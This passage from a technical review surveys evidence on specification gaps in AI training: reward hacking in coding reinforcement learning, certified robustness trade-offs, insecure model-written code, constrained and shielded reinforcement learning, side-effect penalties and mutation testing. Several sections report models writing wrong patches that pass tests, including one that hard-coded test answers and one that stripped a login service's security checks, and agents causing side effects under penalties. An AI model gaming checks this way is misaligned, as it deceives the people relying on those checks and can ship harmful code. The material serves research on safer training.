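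Another weakened reward scored only whether the model's decision was correct and ignored its reasons. Nearly every answer earned full marks almost immediately, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score ended at 0.714, about where it had started, which is much closer to neglect than to displacement. Some other imperfect rewards did no visible harm, including one in which a language model judged the explanations. An incomplete reward therefore doesn't always worsen the quality it leaves out. In this experiment, it did so when the model could easily produce more of something the reward didn't penalize.

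### How common bad tasks are

Shortcuts matter more if the tasks that allow them are common. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how common they are among coding tasks that use test suites, which are not formal checkers. An AI attacker tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A patch counted if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

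The rate at which tasks can be hacked depends heavily on the attacker, so a task that seems safe with today's model may not be safe with next year's. These attackers had instructions to cheat, so their success rate shows how often cheating can pass the tests, but it doesn't show how often a model would cheat if asked only to fix the problem.

Rajan therefore also examined patches already used to train an open coding model. Each had been included because it passed its tests. Of the 873 patches that differed from the known fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from that fix in a case the problem report described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a second reviewer's verdicts put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels.

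Some of these patches were clearly written just to pass the tests. One recognized the random numbers a test used and looked up the answers in a table. Rajan didn't measure what the model learned from such examples, but it may not be much. One experiment that Rajan cites, whose design was fixed in advance, compared training on leaky and sound tests and found a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks.

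### From wrong programs to harm

All this is good evidence that the quality of the tasks limits what a model can learn from a verifier, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. A program that returns 0 instead of solving a packing puzzle has failed without hurting anyone, but the same shortcut could be dangerous elsewhere. If a hospital's specification required only that a dose not be negative, a program that always returned 0 would pass verification, and patients would go without their medicine.

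The experiments with formal verifiers didn't measure any such side effect before and after training. Tan's model may have become more careless about running time or memory, or it may have been just as careless at the start, and the rewards don't show which. The patch experiment came closer, since its hidden tests measured something the verifier didn't check. But those tests were also part of the reward, with a larger bonus for a working patch than for a finished proof, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to the patches if the verifier had been the only source of reward.

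A more worrying example from Rajan is a patch, judged wrong, that removed a login service's checks for a secure connection and a valid signature. The patch passed the tests, so it went into the training data as an example of good work. Nobody seems to have tested whether the model that learned from it now writes less secure code.

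## Cases where the unchecked dimension is a safety hazard

A patch that removes a login service's security checks is a real hazard, but finding one in the training data doesn't show that training makes such patches more common. To show displacement, a study needs three things:

- a measure of the unchecked harm that doesn't come from the check itself
- a baseline, meaning the same kind of agent without the check or before training on it
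- a rise in the harm as pressure on the checked property grows, for example through longer training or a stricter limit.

The delivery robot illustrates all three. If nobody counts scratches, nobody sees the damage. If someone counts them only after training, the robot may have scratched the floor just as often at the start, which would be neglect. A single before-and-after comparison could reflect some other change, such as new wheels. Both explanations are much less plausible if the damage climbs steadily with training.

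Some studies include no measure of the unchecked dimension. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained video-game agents under one restriction at a time, such as staying out of lava. For those runs it plots only the reward and the restricted behavior, so the graphs can't show whether an agent that avoided lava became worse at, for example, keeping its energy up.

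### Classifiers that ignore real changes

An image classifier can change its answer because of alterations too faint for a person to notice. One defense is to prove that this can't happen within a fixed distance of a given image. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, *x* is an image with the correct label *y*, and *f* is the classifier. The certificate states:

> if no pixel of *x′* differs from the same pixel of *x* by more than ε, then *f*(*x′*) = *y*

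This check is formal because it covers every possible *x′* in range. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a published classifier that had this certificate at ε = 0.4 for 87% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The certificate is desirable only if no permitted change alters the digit. This isn't true at 0.4, because a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while a gray stroke of brightness 0.4 appears on the black background, and people may then read a 3 as a 5.

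Let ε\* be the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If ε is below ε\*, every image in range still shows the original digit, so the certificate forces no errors. If ε is at least ε\*, some image in range shows another digit, and a certified classifier must mislabel it. Raising ε only adds images to the range, so the number of forced errors never falls. In the terms used for coverage gaps, robustness at any ε of ε\* or more is a wrong property, because a classifier that agreed with people about every image would fail the check.

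Choosing a better ε has limited benefit, because pixel distances match human perception badly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple and, separately, added random noise to the original. The two changes were the same size by a common measure of distance, although people barely notice the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always matched human judgment would be as hard as solving the classification problem. Writing down the intended specification *S\** poses the same difficulty.

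A simplified version of an example from Tramèr and colleagues shows how a classifier with this fault can still do well on ordinary test images. Each image has two features. The first is +½ or −½ and determines the true label. The second is +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the label in the world at large, but nearly always agrees with it in the tidied-up training data. If the classifier must withstand changes of up to 0.99 in each feature, it has to rely on the second feature, even though the first determines the label, because such a change can reverse the sign of the first but not the second.

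*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested real classifiers for this effect. For each of 100 MNIST test images, the team found the most similar training image of a different digit and altered the original towards it. One attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average, and the other could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Forty people then labeled the results. The team kept the altered images that people now read as a different digit and counted how often each classifier agreed with the human labels.

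The results were mixed. On the attack that changed few pixels, an undefended classifier agreed with people 54% of the time, and five robust ones agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. On the other attack, every classifier, including the undefended one, scored at or near 0%, so the robust ones could hardly do worse.

Tramèr and colleagues got a clearer result a year later, using much the same method and adding a stronger attack:

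| How the attack altered the images | Undefended classifier agrees with people | Five robust classifiers agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 27–58% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

The robust classifiers' scores in the top row are the same as in 2019, but the undefended classifier's score rose from 54% to 80%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The numbers of images are also small, with the 0.3 attack changing people's reading of only 21 of the 100.

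The best evidence of displacement comes from a further experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand larger and larger changes, with ε between 0 and 0.4. As ε rose, the classifiers withstood meaningless changes better but agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even those trained with an ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended classifier did.

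However, these classifiers had no certificates. They were trained on altered images found by a search, which makes a classifier more robust without proving anything. The team tested the certified classifier at a single distance, on all 100 images from the automated 0.4 attack. It gave the original label for 96% of them and agreed with people on 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that ignored the alterations completely should get the same scores, because the attacks failed to change how people read 63% of the first set and 12% of the second.

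The certified classifier's results therefore measure the harm, but nobody ran the same test on an undefended classifier or varied the certified distance. The argument about ε\* proves that a larger certificate forces more errors, but not that an uncertified classifier would have avoided them. In the 2019 experiment, the undefended classifier mostly failed to avoid them. Displacement is well supported for robustness training on MNIST. It is also likely for certificates, but nobody has measured it directly.

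Both papers report early results on small images of digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected the same trade-off on other tasks once robustness there improved. As a partial remedy, they rotated and shifted the training images so that a classifier couldn't rely on the digits being neatly centered. That raised agreement with people, but classifiers trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

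### Code that works but isn't secure

Language models often write programs that work but that an attacker can exploit. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured both function and security on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in Python projects that covers 77 kinds of security weakness. Each task has one set of tests for function and another for security, but passing them does not prove that a program is correct or secure.

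With a coding tool called OpenCode, GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.0% of tasks and the security tests on 28.5%. Averaged over three such tools, four models scored as follows:

| Model | Tasks passed on function | Tasks passed on security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% |

The security column is strict because code that fails only a few of a task's tests can fail the whole task. The same models passed 70% to 80% of the individual security tests.

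The table shows neglect rather than displacement. The gap between the columns grows from 32 to 61 points only because function improved much faster than security. The models at the bottom of the table have the best security scores, but they might well have the worst if pressure to write working code made code less secure. This is only weak evidence against displacement, since the four models differ in many other ways and their developers may also have trained them on security.

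The argument that optimization moves harm to unchecked qualities depends on the qualities competing, and here they seem to compete very little. Le and colleagues built a system called FALCON that runs attacks against a program and reports any that succeed. When coding agents could revise their work using this feedback, the security pass rates of all four models rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and their functional pass rates rose slightly. The extra security took up to five more rounds of work per task, so a reward for finishing quickly could create a conflict that these tests did not measure.

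To test displacement directly, researchers could train a model on functional tests alone and measure the security of its code at several points during training. Measuring the share of working programs that are insecure would distinguish a decline in security from an increase in the number of working programs. For example, if a model writes 40 working programs out of 100 before training and 80 afterwards, and half of the working programs are insecure each time, the number of insecure programs in use could double even though the share is unchanged.

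Le and colleagues' experiments don't allow this comparison because all their training runs included a reward for security. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) reports that several models' security scores rose by 9.39% on average after training on security data. This is consistent with neglect, since the models improved once their training covered the hazard, but it doesn't show that earlier training had made them worse.

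The evidence is better for a narrower displacement, from security flaws that a checker detects to flaws that it misses. Le and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that came half from functional tests and half from a security checker. They tried two existing checkers, one that applies fixed rules to the source code and one that is a trained model. With each, the reward rose throughout training, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests of both function and security eventually fell. That share ended at 38.8% with the fixed rules and 29.5% with the trained checker, compared with 49.3% when FALCON supplied the security reward.

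Displacement would produce a fall like this, and the pressure did increase as training went on. But a program fails the combined score if it is insecure or doesn't work, so some of the fall could come from broken programs. (Combining the two makes sense because, as *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) points out, nobody is likely to adopt secure code that doesn't work.) A score can also fall from a run's best result without falling below the model's starting score.

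Something similar happened without any training. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds to improve its programs for 119 other tasks, using feedback from one of four checkers:

| Source of feedback | Change in programs the checker called secure | Change in programs that passed hidden tests of both qualities |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| Fixed rules applied to the code | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
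| A language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The drop in the last row is too small to count as displacement, since 1.7 points is about two programs out of 119. The language model's verdicts are more troubling in practice, because a developer who trusted them would have thought the programs were steadily improving when they were not.

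### Limiting one danger and raising another

In reinforcement learning, designers often limit a measure of unsafe behavior, such as the time a robot spends in a forbidden area, and let the agent maximize its reward within that limit. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes redundant limits from conflicting ones. A maximum speed and a limit on collisions are probably redundant, because a slower robot also hits fewer things, while a maximum speed and a minimum speed conflict. Tightening one limit should therefore worsen another measure only when the two limits conflict.

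A redundant pair appears in Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained a controller for a simulated car that had to push an object while avoiding danger zones and pillars, with limits that they could change after training:

| Limit on danger zones | Limit on pillars | Reward | Danger-zone cost | Pillar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5.55 | 10.69 | 7.19 |
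| 0 | 25 | 2.64 | 1.40 | 5.23 |
| 25 | 0 | 3.72 | 7.86 | 1.03 |

Tightening either limit reduced both costs. The reward also fell, so the likely reason is that a more cautious car does less of everything, including its task. This is evidence against displacement as a general rule, but both costs always had some limit, so neither was completely unchecked.

In diabetes treatment, blood glucose can be too low or too high, and correcting one tends to cause the other. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested agents that recommend insulin and meals to simulated patients, and added a shield after training. One of the shield's rules concerns only low glucose. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield gives the patient sugar and blocks all insulin.

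A shield with only this rule might leave some patients with glucose that is too high. The shield's own corrections would cause that harm, not anything the agent had learned. The tradeoff might still be worthwhile, because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

Kwon and colleagues' shield predicts a patient's glucose and discourages actions likely to push it too high or too low. For two of the stronger algorithms, it increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. Patients spent less time outside that range, but this figure doesn't show whether high and low glucose both became rarer or one fell while the other rose. The team also had to switch off the predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, just above the emergency level, because small errors there could make the shield recommend sugar repeatedly.

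Limits on an agent's planning can conflict too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) penalized agents for abandoning a plan too soon, for keeping one too long, or for both. Penalizing early abandonment cut premature changes from 55% to 9% in one environment, while the tendency to keep outdated plans stayed the same or rose slightly. Neither fault is a safety hazard, and the trend is weak.

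A limit on a single cost can also leave part of that cost unchecked. According to *MDPO* (2026), which trained robot hands, a limit on total cost doesn't necessarily prevent brief unsafe movements, because a short violation adds little to the total. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found a related problem with averages. In another driving task, they trained a car to keep its average cost below 25. Its cost averaged 24.4 but exceeded 25 in 36% of episodes, where it averaged 46. When they penalized only the excess above 25, the car exceeded 25 in 9% of episodes and earned almost the same reward.

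A penalty can lead an agent to cause harm it otherwise had no reason to cause. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties meant to stop agents from disrupting their surroundings. In one small simulated world, an agent had to walk to a goal past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. Taking the sushi off the belt didn't make the trip shorter. The researchers scored each agent with a measure it couldn't see, where 1 was ideal behavior and 0 meant that it had taken the sushi.

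Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. When the researchers penalized it for any loss of options compared with the starting state, its score fell to 0. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change, so the agent took the sushi away to stop the person from eating it.

In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Without a penalty, it scored 0.98. With a penalty for any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

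These results have a hidden measure of harm and a clear baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 300, but reported only the best result for each design, so the results don't show whether harm rose with penalty strength. A score of 0 at the best setting does mean no strength they tried fixed the problem. They built these worlds to expose such failures, so the scores show that displacement can happen but don't measure how often.

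The agent took the sushi because the penalty, like the certificate with too large an ε, required the wrong behavior. It wasn't trying to save effort, so the cause also differs from the competition for resources in the economic argument. More effort spent satisfying a wrong property leads directly to more harm, even if the agent has time and energy to spare.

A better penalty avoided both failures by comparing the agent's action at each step with doing nothing at that step, including the later consequences of each. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty would not discourage a self-driving car from spilling coffee inside it on a winding road, because if the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway.

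## How an agent can learn of hazards its model omits

The researchers in those experiments could measure each harm because they already knew what to look for. When nobody has described a hazard, an agent may need to learn that its environment model is wrong or that its specification lacks a property, which are very different problems.

Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes a dry floor and someone spills water on it. When the robot brakes, it slides further than the model predicts, and its sensors record the difference. The robot can learn from that without help. But when its wheels scratch the floor, it still arrives where and when the model predicts. A camera pointed at the floor would show that the floor had changed, but whether the change is bad depends on what the owner wants, so the robot can't discover that by checking its predictions.

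### Detecting a wrong model

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), introduced *justified speculative control*, which lets an agent depart from proved actions only after the model has failed. It starts from a proof of the form

> initial condition → [(control; physics)\*] safe

This means that if the initial condition holds, the system stays safe however many times the controller acts and the physical world responds. The control part usually permits several actions in each state, so a learning agent still has choices to make. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X turns the proved formula into two monitors:

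- The *controller monitor* checks whether the proof covers an action in the current state.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the last change in the world fits the model's equations. For example, if a car traveling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, it should cover 11 m and reach 12 m/s.

The agent runs the model monitor first. If the last change fits the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

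The restrictions are lifted when the situation is least familiar because the proof no longer supports them at that point. If the brakes have failed, braking may be useless and swerving may be the only way to avoid a crash. The agent then has no guarantee of safety with or without the restrictions, so a designer might prefer to shut the machine down if stopping is safe.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the agent never violates the safety property, even during training. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. In one version, the model was accurate. In another, the simulator had a 5% chance of suddenly moving the cars closer together, which the model didn't allow for. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each agent from 12,848 starting states:

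| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden shifts, with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden shifts, without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, even when the model was slightly wrong. But the safe agents were not very useful, because they lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer attribute the five crashes to the injected faults. The model monitor can detect a fault only after it happens, which is too late if the fault causes the crash.

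They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations that the model describes. This made little difference when shifts were rare. When the chance of a shift was 50%, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

A strict model monitor can be impractical. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to a highway simulator and found that it did not match their model in most states, so the monitor would have switched the shield off most of the time. They relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. With cars ahead braking hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the shield and in none with it.

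Some of the disagreement between the model and the simulator came from the simulator's default controls, where the "brake" action lowered a target speed. If a car was traveling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct because it matched the written description of the system. They note that such a description may not always exist, and a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the model or the simulator is wrong.

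The network had not learned to brake in time because cars in its training simulator rarely made emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with many more of these stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. But a formal search for failures still led to 4,852 crashes in the default simulation. So experience of a hazard can teach an agent a lot, but ordinary testing can easily miss what the agent hasn't learned.

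### Keeping several models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent start with several models, each with its own safety proof. Software can generate these from a single model, for example by adding an error to the steering or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and it adapts the proof to match. At each step, the agent

1. discards every model that the last observation contradicts
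2. finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models
3. chooses one of those actions.

Suppose the delivery robot is traveling at 2 m/s and has three models of the floor:

| Floor | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 m/s² | 1 m |
| Wet | 1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Oily | 0.5 m/s² | 4 m |

At first the robot must start braking at least 4 m from an obstacle, because it can't rule out oil. If it brakes for a second and slows by 1 m/s, it can rule out every model except the wet-floor one. From then on, 2 m is enough at the same initial speed.

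The agent is guaranteed never to violate the safety property if an accurate model is among the candidates. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so the agent never discards it, and the agent takes only actions that are safe under all the models it has kept.

But if the floor is icy and the brakes slow the robot by only 0.2 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop, so braking 4 m from an obstacle is too late. The first second of braking rules out all three models. The rule then gives no protection, because with no models left, every action counts as safe under all of them.

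Adding a model of an icy floor to the list would solve this, but the robot would then have to start braking 10 m away until it had ruled out ice. With enough models, there might be no action that is safe under all of them, but the proof assumes there always is one.

The agent can learn faster by experimenting, for instance by braking in an empty corridor to test the floor. Fulton and Platzer prove that an agent that keeps experimenting eventually eliminates every wrong model, if it can always disprove each one with an action that is safe under all the models.

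One test of the method used the car-following task, with an unknown factor that changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent committed no safety violations, had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control, and earned more reward. In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. The car restored its full list of models between the two parts.

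These experiments confirm the theorem, but they don't test its main assumption, which is that the true model is on the list. The researchers made sure it was, but a real designer would have to think of that model to include it.

### Shields that learn from data

A list of models is a fairly crude way to describe uncertainty. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let an expert write one model with unknown quantities. In their example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its brakes don't respond exactly as commanded. If the driver commands an acceleration *u*, the actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −*B*, the shield can count on a braking rate of only

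> (lowest possible θ) · *B* − (highest possible φ)

As the train collects measurements, the bounds on θ and φ tighten and the shield lets it brake later. Feng and colleagues prove safety in advance for all permitted values of the bounds, so the train doesn't need a new proof each time they tighten. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also depends on the equation having the right form. If the brakes weakened as they heated up, no fixed θ and φ would describe them.

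A shield can learn a range of possible probabilities for a random event. Suppose the robot has crossed a ramp 1,000 times without falling. The best single estimate of the risk is zero, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3% per crossing. If the owner accepts a 1% risk per run, a shield that used the single estimate would allow any number of crossings per run, while one that used the upper bound would allow only three. After 10,000 safe crossings, the upper bound would fall to about 0.03%, and the second shield could allow about 33 crossings per run.

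Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields of this cautious kind. They prove that their shield allows every policy that is safe throughout the range and blocks all others. In their experiments, the shields kept agents safe and performance improved with more data, while agents with shields based on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement. The data comes from earlier runs or a simulator, so it has to represent the world where the agent will act. If the simulator has no wind and the real ramp does, more simulated crossings will narrow the range around the wrong values.

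In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns to recover from danger. It learns one policy for the task and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If the chance is too high, the backup policy acts instead. The task policy also learns to give the blocked action a value of zero, which should make it less dependent on the shield.

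How far anyone can trust the estimate depends on what the agent knows:

- If it knows the true probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step.
- If it estimates them by counting outcomes, it must first try every action in every state many times. The number of tries grows with the square of (steps of lookahead ÷ permitted error). For 10 steps and an error of 0.01, that factor alone is a million.
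- If it has no model and learns the chance of a violation directly, the estimate becomes reliable only as training converges.

In small test worlds, agents that did not know the true probabilities nearly always reached the intended level of safety, and most of the exceptions occurred in the larger worlds. But an agent that learns the risk directly has to experience some violations, which is unacceptable for many real hazards.

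### Repairing a failed assumption

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) go further and let software rewrite part of the specification. Their main example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

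When high water and methane do occur together, no action can satisfy both requirements. The software first weakens the failed assumption, then finds that the requirements can no longer both be met, so it weakens one of them. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The software then builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

In tests where the assumption failed, agents with the adaptive shield always complied with the specification and agents with fixed shields never did. However, Georgescu and colleagues measured compliance against the repaired requirements, so leaving the pump off while the water is high counts as success if methane is present. That is probably the right choice for a mine, but the software chooses between the two dangers automatically, though an engineer can read the new rule afterwards.

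Georgescu and colleagues also prove that any behavior that met the old requirements meets the repaired ones. Repair can therefore relax a requirement but cannot add one about a hazard the engineer left out.

### Where the safety property comes from

All of these methods learn about the world, but people still supply the definition of safety:

| Method | What it learns | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
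| Justified speculative control | Whether the model still fits | The safety property and one model |
| Off-model learning | Which candidate model fits | The safety property, and an initial model or data |
| Feng and colleagues | Bounds on unknown quantities | The safety property and a model with unknowns |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A range for each probability | The safety property as a logical formula |
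| Goodall and Belardinelli | The chance of a violation | The safety property as an automaton that recognizes violations |
| Georgescu and colleagues | Which assumptions have failed | The initial requirements, which the software may weaken |

None of them would discover that scratching the floor is bad. Delgrange (2026) suggests in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that a language model could propose specifications from people's instructions or from an agent's experience in an unfamiliar place. A verifier would then check programs against those specifications. This is a research agenda and has no experiments yet.

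The idea is promising because a language model's training text describes far more hazards than any one engineer is likely to list, and the model might well generate a rule against scratching floors. But, as Lahiri argued, a person would still have to decide whether the rule is right.

### Penalizing side effects

Another approach is to discourage the agent from making large changes to its surroundings, without naming any particular harm. Many unlisted harms involve breaking something, using it up or putting it out of reach, so an agent that changes little will avoid many of them.

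*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the designer supplies several auxiliary goals in addition to the task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal. If *a*₀ means doing nothing, the penalty is

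> PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

and the agent trains on the adjusted reward

> *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE keeps its size comparable across tasks. SCALE can be the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing.

Suppose a robot in a small grid world has to reach a goal, and a box is in the way. Reaching the goal earns 10 and each step costs 0.5. The robot can push the box into a corner and arrive in 8 steps, for a total of 6, or walk around it in 10 steps, for a total of 5. Once in the corner, the box can't be moved, and it blocks a fire exit that nobody told the robot about.

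The two auxiliary goals are to move the box to a loading bay and to reach a charger. Each starts with a value of 10, and for simplicity SCALE stays at 20. Pushing the box into the corner cuts the value of the loading-bay goal from 10 to 0, for a scaled penalty of 0.5. Suppose each ordinary step changes the value of the charger goal by 0.4, for a scaled penalty of 0.02. The whole trip then has a scaled penalty of 0.64 if the robot pushes the box and 0.2 if it walks around it.

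| λ | Push the box | Walk around | Stay still | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Push |
| 1 | 5.36 | 4.8 | 0 | Push |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4 | 0 | Walk around |
| 30 | −13.2 | −1 | 0 | Stay still |

With a suitable λ, the robot keeps the fire exit clear because pushing the box would also ruin the loading-bay goal, even though neither auxiliary goal involves fire. If the charger were the only auxiliary goal, the robot would push the box at every value of λ that let it move at all.

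*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the serious objection that the method protects the agent's own options. A scratched floor doesn't make it harder for the robot to reach a charger or move a box, so the robot would receive no extra penalty for scratching it. The same is true of an agent that leaks a patient's medical record. The penalty is therefore best suited to harms that also limit what the agent can do.

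The method also penalizes improvements. Because the formula uses the absolute size of the change, clearing a blocked corridor can incur as large a penalty as blocking it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* argues that this helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative effects, which spares useful changes but requires a reliable way to tell which effects are negative.

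The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as the better of Krakovna and colleagues' penalties does, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. A robot that finds a tap running can leave it on without a penalty, and may incur one for turning it off if a flood would have changed what the robot could do.

### Human feedback and incident reports

People can tell an agent about harms that its own options don't reflect. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Saisubramanian and colleagues use feedback to teach agents a penalty for side effects. The delivery robot's owner could mark the trips that damaged the floor without formally defining a scratch.

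In that method the task comes first, and the agent reduces side effects only within a permitted loss of performance, called the slack. The robot earns 11 on the route that scratches the floor and 10 on the one that doesn't. With a slack of 1 it would switch routes, but with a slack of 0.5 it would keep scratching the floor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order, so the agent must first satisfy a limit on harm and can then pursue its task within that limit. This seems better for serious harms, though a badly learned limit could stop the agent from doing anything useful.

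Feedback is also limited to damage that someone notices, and the robot may learn the wrong lesson from it. If every trip the owner marked as damaging used route B, the robot might learn to avoid route B rather than to avoid scratching floors, and it would then scratch the floors of the next building.

An incident report can help a developer work out why the checker accepted actions that led to a bad outcome. If the outcome violated a stated property, the fault is probably in the model or the trusted base, although a shield that permits some risk will occasionally allow a violation by chance. If the outcome was harmful but violated no stated property, the fault is in the specification.

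If the robot slid into a wall, it violated the rule against collisions, and more data about braking would improve its model. More braking data won't help if the robot scratched the floor, because no rule forbids that. Instead, someone has to write a new property, add the condition of the floor to the model and give the robot a way to detect scratches.

A lack of complaints is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people may not notice all the damage. If 3,000 trips pass without a complaint, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 1,000 leads to a complaint. But if people notice only a tenth of the scratches, the robot could still be scratching the floor on nearly one trip in 100.

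## Measuring what a specification leaves open

Incident reports reveal a coverage gap only after it has caused damage, but a developer can find many gaps earlier by testing the specification itself. It is easiest to test whether the specification constrains the program it comes with, since this requires only the program, the specification and the checker. Testing whether the specification matches what people asked for is harder, and testing for hazards that nobody has listed is harder still.

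### Mutation score

The usual method is to take a working program, make many small changes to it, and run the checker on each altered version, called a *mutant*. If the checker rejects a mutant, the specification has *killed* it. If the mutant verifies, it *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share that the specification rejects:

> mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants killed + mutants that survive)

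Mutants that don't compile or that run out of time are left out of the count.

Take the Max method, whose weak postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as each input. The stronger version also requires the result to equal one of the inputs. Here are four altered versions:

| Altered version | Result for doses of 40 and 50 | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
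| Return the sum | 90 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the maximum plus one | 51 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the minimum | 40 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Return the first input | 40 | Rejects | Rejects |

The weak specification scores 50% and the stronger one 100%, but 100% means only that the stronger specification rejected these four changes. If we add a version that prints both doses to a log and another that counts to a billion before returning the right answer, the stronger specification accepts both, and its score falls to 67%.

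A mutation score depends on which mutants are used. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models write postconditions, scored each model against mutants generated by fixed rules and mutants written by a language model. Without the language model's mutants, the completeness score of Claude 4.5 rose from 0.21 to 0.29. The scores leveled off as the number of mutants grew, so adding more mutants of the same kinds reveals little.

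A high score also doesn't mean the specification is right. If a programmer thought Max was supposed to add the doses, wrote `c := a + b` and specified that the result equals *a* + *b*, the specification would reject every mutant that returned anything else. It would score 100%, even though the patient would get the sum of the doses, 90, instead of the larger dose.

### Weak specifications in existing programs

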